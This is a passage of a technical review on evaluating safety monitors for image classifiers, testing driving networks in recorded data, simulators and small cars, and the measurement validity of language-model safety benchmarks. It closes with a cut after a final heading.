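Maximising the F1 score can also produce a useless monitor. In 116 of 864 early runs, the threshold with the best F1 score made the monitor reject every image. The invented test with 1,000 novel images shows how this can happen. Of its 2,000 predictions, 1,050 are wrong, so a monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 52.5% and an F1 score of 69%. With 100 novel images, the same monitor would have an F1 score of 24%. Dang and colleagues therefore also tried the g-mean, √(recall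 × specificity), where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of zero, so its g-mean is also zero.

The p-values are tiny, some below one in a billion, but the statistical tests wrongly assume that the results are independent, when they all come from three familiar datasets and two types of network. The tests also use ranks, so they show that one approach usually beats another but not by how much.

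A badly chosen threshold can make a method look useless. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 datasets and concluded that they were no more accurate than a random monitor. On familiar German traffic signs, the classifier alone scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Adding a monitor lowered the score to between 0.50 and 0.64.

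One of the three, ODIN, rejected at least 99% of the familiar German signs in three of the tests. ODIN divides the network's raw outputs by a large number, here 1,000, before converting them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities almost equal. With 43 kinds of sign, equal probabilities would each be 0.0233, and the threshold was 0.0237, so a tiny change in the threshold could have reversed most of ODIN's decisions. Ferreira and colleagues had to choose this threshold themselves, and their threats section names bad parameter choices as a possible source of wrong conclusions. A bad parameter choice is a more plausible explanation of ODIN's results on these signs than a failure of the method.

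### Measuring the whole system

Even a correct count of errors treats every error alike. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin and colleagues propose three measures for the system that contains the monitor. Each prediction gets a safety score and a mission score, and the measures compare averages:

- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual hazard = safety with perfect predictions − safety with the monitor
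- Availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

The simplest scoring gives each prediction a safety score and a mission score, each either 0 or 1. The safety score is 0 only when an error raises no alarm, and the mission score is 0 only when a correct prediction raises one. In the road-sign example, there are 100 errors in 1,000 images, so average safety without a monitor is 0.900. Monitor A catches 70 of the errors, which raises average safety to 0.970, so the safety gain is 0.070 and the residual hazard is 0.030. Its 180 false alarms make the availability cost 0.180.

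Now suppose, as before, that ten of the errors are misread stop signs, of which A catches four and B nine, and count each of those as ten ordinary errors:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain, all errors equal | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Residual hazard, all errors equal | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Safety gain, stop signs count tenfold | 0.106 | 0.141 |
| Residual hazard, stop signs count tenfold | 0.084 | 0.049 |
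| Availability cost | 0.180 | 0.045 |

B is now better on every measure. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and someone could choose it to favour B. But a plain error count also uses a factor, of one, which readers rarely notice.

False alarms can be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that has lost its position and must find somewhere to land in a city. The monitor checks each candidate area at higher resolution and rejects it if it contains a road or a building. If no candidate survives, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on the unsafe areas it rejected, but about a third (a gain of 0.108, with 0.212 remaining) when scored on the safety of the place where the drone would come down. The first score did not count cases where the monitor rejected a good landing area and left the drone with nothing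 better than the parachute.

To use these measures, researchers have to work out the consequences of each prediction. They can count collisions in simulated driving, but most image datasets provide only labels, so they have to make assumptions about the consequences. The main advantage of the method is that researchers have to write those assumptions down.

### The case for detecting novelty

Recognising novelty has uses that an error count does not measure. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a system that has no category for dogs. If fog causes an error, the car might clean up the image or switch to another sensor and try again. With the dog, trying again can't help, because the system has no correct category to choose. Engineers therefore learn more about how the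 car should react from an alarm that identifies the input as novel than from one that means only "probably wrong".

The other main argument is that nobody can collect errors from unforeseen conditions in advance. An error score covers only the errors in the test set, and the rare accident that matters may resemble none of them. A novelty detector needs only the training data, so it might respond to a condition that nobody thought to test. This is a good reason to install one but a weaker reason to trust its score, because somebody also had to think of the novel images in the test, and Dang and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the threat in advance improves the threshold.

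The error definition also counts lucky guesses as safe, which seems odd. At the brightness where the CIFAR-10 classifier is right 55% of the time, a car maker might reasonably want to reject all its predictions, but the error definition would count more than half of those rejections as false alarms. Guérin and colleagues come close to the car maker's view when they suggest that one could call a set of images out-of-distribution if accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. However, that criterion applies to a set of images, and a monitor has to judge them one at a time.

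*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out-of-model-scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features its predictions normally rely on. The system should then discard the prediction, even if it happens to be correct. Guérin and colleagues define the term differently, so detection rates for "out-of-model-scope" inputs may not be comparable across studies.

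The two sides have moved closer. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), including Joris Guérin, study systems that find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They treat three kinds of monitor as complementary: one checks that the aircraft is within its declared operating conditions, one looks for inputs unlike the training data, and one looks for signs that the model is failing. They note that the European aviation regulator, EASA, also sees a need for novelty monitoring. But they describe the purpose of all three as rejecting incorrect predictions, so they accept novelty detection as a method and still judge success by errors.

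That seems right for a claim about safety. Researchers who claim that their monitor prevents errors have to count errors, including those on familiar images. If they claim only that it recognises new kinds of object, novelty labels are the appropriate ground truth. Guérin and colleagues also want novel images in tests that score errors, so both sides agree on including them.

### Whether detectors measure novelty

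Many detectors may not measure novelty well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier has no reason to learn what distinguishes its classes from everything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

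To estimate how well any method using a network's features could separate familiar from novel inputs, researchers trained a linear classifier on examples of both. A real monitor would not have the novel examples to train on. Even with them, the classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups on difficult datasets. Its error was still over 5% when it used features from a very large network pretrained on internet images. A more flexible classifier might find differences that the linear one missed.

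Uncertainty also differs from novelty. Photographs that contain several familiar objects make a classifier uncertain because several labels fit. Uncertainty scores separated such photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Rejecting the crowded photographs is a mistake for a novelty detector but may be sensible for an error detector, since the classifier is more likely to choose a label that the dataset counts as wrong. An uncertainty score could therefore fail Li and colleagues' test and still be useful in a car.

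Training the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of unusual images didn't solve the problem either. It improved detection on most of the novel datasets, but accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%. A study that reported only detection would have missed that drop.

### Familiar objects in "novel" test sets

A novelty score also depends on whether the images treated as novel are novel. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 images from each of 12 datasets that researchers had used as novel for classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In three of the datasets, more than half the images contained an object from those classes. The share was 59.5% in Places, a set of scenes, 57.0% in Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi, and 2.5% in the cleanest set. Some of the overlap came from related categories, such as "hayfield"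 in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The remaining overlap came from objects that appeared incidentally, such as a zebra in a collection of striped textures.

Researchers usually set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images, then report its miss rate, the share of novel images it accepts. A perfect detector would accept every Places image that shows a familiar object, so its reported miss rate would be about 60%.

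Contamination can also penalise the better model. In one picture of a flying fox, a strong network confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which counted as a miss. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" and got credit for its low confidence. Scoring by errors wouldn't fix this unless somebody relabelled the picture, because "orange" would still count as wrong.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar objects from Species, the miss rate fell by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 25.6% for the highest class probability. They then built a cleaner set, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images themselves.

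*COSTARR* (2025) supports their finding with a comparison on the scene datasets Places and SUN. The COSTARR method had appeared worse than a rival, PostMax, but the images responsible turned out to show familiar objects. The check covered only images that PostMax rejected and COSTARR accepted. Inspecting the opposite cases too would have shown whether contamination ever helped COSTARR.

Contamination can affect the fitting data as well as the test. Suppose researchers designate "yield" signs as novel but leave them among the images they use to fit the monitor. The monitor then learns to accept yield signs as ordinary, and every acceptance counts as a miss. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports this fault in a benchmark already in use and finds that it inverts the score rather than just worsening it. Researchers can avoid the fault by removing the whole class before fitting.

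The set of familiar images also contains mistakes. A recent relabeling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) had annotators examine these 2,597 images with the help of a language model and reverse image search. They found that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, 962 contained an object from one of those classes, and 980 were too ambiguous to decide.

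They turned the 655 images into a new test set, and every combination of classifier and detector they tried missed at least 51% of them. The images are unusually hard because people had already mistaken them for familiar ones, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the original label. The miss rate for ordinary novel objects should be lower. The 655 images also affect older results. They make up 1.3% of the validation set, so a perfect detector allowed to reject 5% of "familiar" images would use about a quarter of that allowance on images that are actually novel.

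## From recorded data and simulators to driving (2018–2026)

Most evaluations of monitors and classifiers use separate images, so a wrong answer has no effect on the next image. When a network steers a car, its errors affect the images it receives later. If it steers slightly too far right, the next camera image shows the road from further right, and the network has to respond to that view. Researchers call a test online if it includes this feedback and offline if it doesn't.

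Researchers can test a driving network in four main settings. With recorded images, they compare the network's steering angle for each image with the angle a human driver chose. In a simulator, the network steers, so its choices affect the images it receives next. A small physical car adds camera noise, changing light, friction and a delay between a command and the wheels' movement. A road vehicle adds higher speeds, traffic and people who react to it. Each setting is more realistic than the one before, but a result from one may not hold in the next.

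### Equal errors, different driving

Suppose two controllers each steer a car along a straight road at 10 metres per second, giving ten commands a second. The correct steering angle is always zero. One controller alternates between steering 1° too far right and 1° too far left, and the other always steers 1° too far right. On recorded images, both have an average absolute error of 1°.

If a car's axles are 2.7 m apart, a 1° error in the angle of its front wheels changes its direction by tan(1°) ÷ 2.7, or about 0.0065 radians, for every metre it travels. If the error stays constant, the car drifts sideways by about 0.0065 × s² ÷ 2 metres after s metres.

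| Distance travelled | Drift, alternating errors | Drift, errors all to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2 cm | 8 cm |
| 10 m | 3 cm | 32 cm |
| 15 m | 5 cm | 73 cm |
| 20 m | 6 cm | 129 cm |

A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side, so the second car leaves its lane after about 16 m. Averaging the signed errors would distinguish these two controllers (0° against 1°), but a controller that erred to the right for 20 m and then to the left for 20 m would also average 0° and still leave the lane.

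The example assumes neither controller reacts to the drift. A good controller would detect the shift in the lane markings and steer back, while a bad one might do worse in the unfamiliar position. Recorded images can't show which will happen, because they contain only views from the path the human drove.

### Recorded images against simulated driving

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues compared offline and online tests of three publicly available steering networks in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). They generated 90 scenarios with varied roads, weather and traffic in PreScan, a commercial simulator. In the offline test, each network predicted steering angles for a fixed sequence of simulated images, while in the online test it steered the simulated car. Both tests used the same simulator, so differences in image quality can't explain the difference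 in results. A network passed offline if its average error was below 2.5°, and online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

| Network | Passed both | Failed only offline | Failed only online | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 1 | 40 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 57 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 1 | 53 | 23 |

Offline testing missed 150 of the 224 online failures. In one of them, the steering error was below 1° on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the centre.

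Ul Haq and colleagues also report that large offline errors always led to unsafe driving, although their table shows this in 74 of 76 cases. But 83% of online runs failed, so 76 runs chosen at random would have included about 63 failures.

The offline threshold was probably too lenient. It was set at 2.5° because an error of that size was expected to take a car one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5° off course, but a constant steering error makes a car turn, so one with axles 2.7 m apart would drift about four metres in that time. A stricter threshold would have caught more of the failures offline. However, the rank correlation between average steering error and the car's greatest distance from the centre doesn't depend on a threshold, and it was below 0.5 for every network.

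They then looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, in which the offline test, which takes fewer resources, would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they had no rule that predicted agreement between the tests more than 71% of the time. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) cite a similar 2018 finding by Codevilla and colleagues that two networks with similar prediction errors can differ greatly in how well they drive.

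### The same test twice

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although neither the program nor the test has changed. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin looked for flaky tests in simulated driving in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025). According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), they found that about a third of the scenarios they ran in CARLA, a popular open-source simulator, were potentially flaky, with causes including bugs and the software that draws the images.

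The share varies widely between studies. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure. The researchers discarded those tests, which makes a dataset tidier but probably also removes borderline cases in which the car barely stays on the road.

Some of the variation between simulated runs is realistic. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists changes in how long a neural network takes to run and delays in passing messages between programs. A real car has such delays too, so forcing every simulated run to be identical could hide a real danger.

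Flaky tests also make it harder to compare settings. If a car crashes in 30% of runs of the same scenario, two runs in the same simulator will have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If researchers run each scenario only once in each of two simulators, they can't separate this variation from a difference between the simulators.

Repeated runs would solve the problem, but they are slow. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each in CARLA, so running 100 of them ten times would take about nine days on one machine. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Amini, Naseri and Nejati tried to reduce the number of runs needed by training classifiers to recognise flaky tests.

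### From one simulator to another

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested one pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In each simulator, a search program produced 400 scenarios in which the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 57% of the PreScan scenarios and 59% of the Pro-SiVIC ones, which makes the simulators look interchangeable.

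But the two simulators often disagreed on individual scenarios. Only 78 (34%) of PreScan's 229 failures were still failures when rerun in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 (90%) of Pro-SiVIC's 236 failures were still failures in PreScan. Of the 151 failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 no longer involved even a near miss. Most of the disagreement therefore came from how the car and the pedestrian moved, not from whether the system recognised the pedestrian.

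The search may have contributed to the loss, since scenarios chosen for being extreme in one simulator tend to be less extreme in another. But this doesn't explain why so many more failures carried over in one direction than in the other. The only diagnosis that held in both simulators was that the system tended to fail when the car went faster than 72 km/h.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for lane-keeping failures in two simulators at once. They then reran a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid if it occurred every time. On average, 70% were valid, compared with 47% of the failures from searches that used one simulator. But the comparison is uneven, because failures found in a single simulator had to recur in both other simulators. If 70% of failures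 recurred in each additional simulator independently, 49% would recur in two, so the stricter requirement could account for nearly all of the gap.

Simulators, like language-model judges, can agree because they share an error. If all three simulators leave out the same steering delay, their results can match each other and still differ from how the car behaves.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, simplified simulators with slower, more detailed ones, using two driving systems that also run on research cars, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The pass-or-fail results from the two types of simulator matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all of these matches were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios resulted in a failure in both types.

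Much of this agreement could be chance. The study's precision and recall figures imply a Cohen's kappa of about 0.04 for Autoware Mini and −0.13 for FrenetiX, so on these scenarios the fast simulator's verdict was almost no help in predicting the detailed simulator's verdict. Each scenario ran only once in each simulator, so flakiness may explain part of the disagreement.

The team's tool, SimFusion, predicts where the two simulators will agree and runs only the remaining scenarios in the detailed one. In the same time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. The researchers credit the predictions, but most of the gain seems to come from using both simulators, because SimFusion found only 17% to 22% more failures than a version that chose between them at random.

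### From a simulator to a small car

Stocco and colleagues compared a simulator with a physical car. The one-sixteenth-scale car drove at up to 5 km/h on an empty 11-metre track, which they also recreated in the simulator. They used three network designs and first checked that each could drive 50 laps in both settings without leaving the track. Then they altered the camera images during the drive, either with corruptions such as blur and fog or with an adversarial pattern designed to force the car left or right. Each condition ran for one lap in each setting.

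| | Corrupted images: simulator | Corrupted images: small car | Adversarial images: simulator | Adversarial images: small car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 | 4 | 14 |
| Left the track and recovered | 45 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Left the track for good | 152 | 191 | 28 | 22 |

With corrupted images, the simulated and physical cars failed a similar number of times (197 and 206), but the physical car was less likely to recover. With adversarial images, the simulated car did worse. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real camera images makes the adversarial pattern less effective. They also scored each failure's severity, and the scores matched in 58% of the corrupted conditions and 56% of the adversarial ones.

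In normal driving, the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable in the simulator and on the physical track, but the cars' positions on the track differed. Measuring only steering would have made the simulator look like an excellent substitute. The difference in position is less certain than it looks, because the simulator recorded the car's exact position, while the researchers estimated the physical car's position from its camera images using another neural network. The estimates were off by 2.3 cm on average on a track 52 cm wide, which may partly explain why the physical car's path looked less smooth.

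The networks are also a confounder. The researchers trained one version of each design on simulated images and another on real ones, so the network changed along with the setting. Running each version several times would have measured flakiness, and training several versions for each setting would have shown how much of the difference came from training.

### A monitor depends on its controller

Even within one simulator, a result may not carry over when the controller changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a controller to drive in CARLA and saved it at five stages of training. They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, with and without a monitor that used laser sensing to detect obstacles and brake. The monitor stayed the same throughout. Its coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that it prevents, so:

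Crashes per km with the monitor = crashes per km without it × (1 − coverage)

The table compares the controller at stage 2 with the same controller at stage 5:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor: stage 2 | Stage 5 | Coverage: stage 2 | Stage 5 | Crashes per km, with monitor: stage 2 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
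| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

By stage 5, further training had made the controller safer in all four kinds of traffic when it drove without the monitor, but with the monitor it crashed more often in all four. The training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. Someone who assumed that the coverage from stage 2 still applied would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km at stage 5, but the actual figure was 0.174.

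Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. They trained only one controller, which was still far too dangerous to use. They also give no margins of error, and the difference between 0.120 and 0.125 could easily be chance. The fall in coverage is harder to dismiss, since it was at least 14 percentage points in every kind of traffic. A monitor's measured coverage therefore applies only to the controller it was tested with, and engineers who retrain the controller need to test the two together again.

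### Simulation or physical tests

Terrosi and colleagues let each simulated controller drive until it crashed or reached its destination, then replayed the same drive and allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Nobody could have done this experiment on a road. The main advantages of simulation are that researchers can hold everything else fixed, repeat a dangerous event and hurt nobody. But because the monitor could brake only when a crash was about to happen, the experiment left out crashes that a real monitor might cause by braking for no reason.

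The best argument for physical tests is that a simulator contains only what somebody thought to program. Camera noise, uneven light and mechanical delays affect a physical car whether or not anyone planned to test them. But physical tests are slow and hard to repeat exactly. Stocco and colleagues had to keep recharging their car because a low battery made it drive worse. A small car on an empty track also can't show what a full-size one would do in traffic, and none of these comparisons included a full-size car.

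Broad findings, such as the pedestrian-warning system's weakness at high speed, have transferred better than results for individual scenarios. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 also found many conflicting results for individual scenarios, but they compared simulators only with each other, so they can't show which failures would occur in a physical car.

I think simulation is therefore better for finding possible failures than for showing that a situation is safe. Researchers often retest the failures they find, but they also need to retest some of the passes. In 2026, Sorokin and colleagues retested samples of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, and 20% of the emergency-braking sample and 16% of the FrenetiX sample failed in the detailed simulator.

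Stocco and colleagues found that the physical car failed in 25 of 86 conditions that the simulated car had passed. They propose retesting only the half in which the network was most uncertain during the simulation. This would have saved about 13 hours and found 21 of the 25 failures. They report that the method missed 5% of severe failures, but they calculated this by dividing the four missed failures by all 86 conditions. There were 21 severe failures, so the method missed 19% of them. Testing a random sample of the skipped conditions would let engineers estimate how many severe failures remain.

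## What safety benchmarks for language models measure (2021–2026)

A language model's safety is harder to observe than whether a driving network kept a car in its lane. Developers usually report a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and give the score a broad name such as "safety" or "bias". Several studies from 2026 tested whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in the same order. The benchmarks mostly agree on fraud and adult content, but for privacy, hate and political campaigning the order depends heavily on the benchmark.

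### From a concept to a score

AI researchers borrowed their tools for this problem from the social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach applied measurement theory to computer systems that make decisions about people in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). The theory deals with constructs, which are ideas such as socioeconomic status that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Each inference depends on assumptions that researchers should state and test before using the results. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of measuring "employee quality" by past salary. A hiring program built on that measure would favour people whom earlier employers had paid well, even if those employers had discriminated.

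Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extended the approach to generative AI. They distinguish the background concept (everything people mean by a word), an explicit definition, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting scores. Their main example is text that demeans social groups:

| Level | In this example | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All social groups, and every sense of "demeaning" | |
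| Definition | Women, people over 40 and people with disabilities; patterns such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases | Other groups, slurs, and remarks that call disabled people "inspirational" |
| Instrument | Annotators count each pattern in each response, and a program adds the counts | Remarks the annotators miss, and differences in severity |
| Score | A total for a sample of responses | Anything the model says to users unlike those in the sample |

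Even adding up the counts involves a judgment. A response that compares a group to furniture twice scores 2, while one that calls once for treating people like animals scores 1. Someone who sees only the total can't tell which kind of statement the model wrote.

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it, without first defining the concept explicitly. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotype benchmarks, left individual crowdworkers to decide questions such as whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. If two such benchmarks disagree, nobody can say whether one of them is faulty or whether they measure different things. An explicit definition also lets people who can't read the code, including members of the groups concerned, raise objections before scoring begins.

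### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody has a correct safety score to compare a benchmark with. Cronbach and Meehl faced the same problem with tests of anxiety in 1955, and researchers still use their solution, which is to collect several kinds of indirect evidence.

Content evidence concerns whether a measure covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else. If people with disabilities point out that the list of demeaning patterns omits "inspirational", their objection is content evidence against the list.

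Convergent evidence comes from agreement with other measures of the same or a similar concept. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. One, AgentHarm, gives harmful multi-step tasks to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. The other uses jailbreaks, prompts worded to get round a model's safety training. Across 19 models, the two safety scores correlated at 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. The uncertainty is large (0.17 to 0.97), but one would hope for such agreement between two tests of much the same behaviour.

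Discriminant evidence is a lack of close agreement between a measure and measures of different concepts. For example, a furious reply about a broken printer is hostile but demeans no social group. If scores for demeaning text rose and fell with a general measure of hostility, they would probably be measuring hostility.

Predictive evidence shows that a test's scores forecast something outside the test. Wallach and colleagues suggest checking whether the scores predict which prompts mentioned the chosen groups, since demeaning text often appears in replies to such prompts. A program that only counted the groups' names would probably also pass this check, so discriminant evidence is needed as well. For a safety benchmark, the most useful thing to predict would be harm in actual use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues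 40 benchmarks and reports that nobody has validated their results against records of real incidents.

### What reviews of benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how benchmark makers deal with construct validity. Its 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

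| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measure | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition | about 37% (47.8% of those with a definition) |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chose at least some items because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |

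Choosing convenient questions can change what a test measures. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define what they measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose items that represent the whole task, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They also recommend checking whether test items have leaked into training data, using statistics to compare models, studying models' errors, and arguing openly for the benchmark's validity.

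Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems meant to test reasoning. The problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the researchers would assess how much each contributes to the score. A model can also reason correctly but make an arithmetic mistake, so they suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program would calculate. Models also do significantly worse on new questions of the same type, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data.

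The review's measurements are approximate. A second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, and agreement was 0.524 on a statistic similar to kappa. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks in the review concerned alignment, and the review excluded benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks that measure only safety. It found that 81% tested only for known risks, usually with fixed prompts, and that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished degrees of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

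A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of test prompts that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The table applies their formula to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024:

| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per 100,000 | Expected requests not refused per 100,000 |
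|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

(For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues print the equivalent of 1,150 and 120, which don't follow from the formula.) The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the expected numbers differ by a factor of about 800. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts. It also ignores severity, even though one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

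### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. They dropped four on which the models scored too similarly and four whose rankings depended on how models formatted their answers. Convergent evidence normally requires an already validated measure, and few benchmarks have been validated. They therefore grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each is meant to measure. They then used rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, to test whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups.

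Benchmarks for the same capability ranked the models consistently, but those for the same safety property (bias, refusal or detecting unsafe content) often didn't, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, so the capability benchmarks have convergent evidence of validity but little discriminant evidence.

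Tests of refusal and over-refusal clearly measured different things, since models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. Researchers designed tests for it because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for refusal.

The design of a benchmark also affected its rankings. Results for racial bias and gender bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than results for gender bias from different benchmarks. In a separate analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

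Sound safety benchmarks can agree only weakly, because bias may consist of several tendencies that don't occur together, and each benchmark may test a different one. Desai and colleagues make this point and add that vague definitions often make it impossible to tell a faulty test from one that defines bias differently. In either case, a single score called "bias" is misleading. The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so they don't depend on one generation of models.

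### Which harm categories held up

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, chose five benchmarks that should agree because they all take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer (the judge model with its instructions and scale). They then used each scorer to rate 13 open models' answers to each set of prompts, giving 25 combinations of prompts and scorer. Changing the scorer altered a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts), although they call this difference only suggestive.

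They also examined ten harm categories. For each category, the convergent figure below is the average rank correlation between different benchmarks on that category. The discriminant figure is the average correlation between that category and the others within the same benchmark. If the categories capture distinct harms, the convergent figure should be higher.

| Harm category | Convergent | Discriminant |
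|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four categories pass, but none by more than 0.03. With 13 models, the difference between fraud passing and malware failing could easily be due to chance. The drop to the last three rows is much larger. For privacy, a model's rank depends more on which benchmark is used than on the prompts being about privacy.

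The study's choice of models also made high correlations fairly easy to get. Three of the 13 models were "abliterated", meaning altered to stop refusing. Such models will look unsafe on most tests in most categories, which raises all the correlations. The correlations of about 0.8 between different harms suggest that these benchmarks mostly measure a general willingness to comply, so a low score for fraud may be weak evidence about fraud in particular.

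Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most. Some asked how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. One scorer penalizes any substantial explanation, while another penalizes only usable instructions. The two scorers define a privacy harm differently, which is not apparent from their shared label. The prompts under a label also differ between benchmarks, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the comparison as exploratory.

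### Benchmarks for agents

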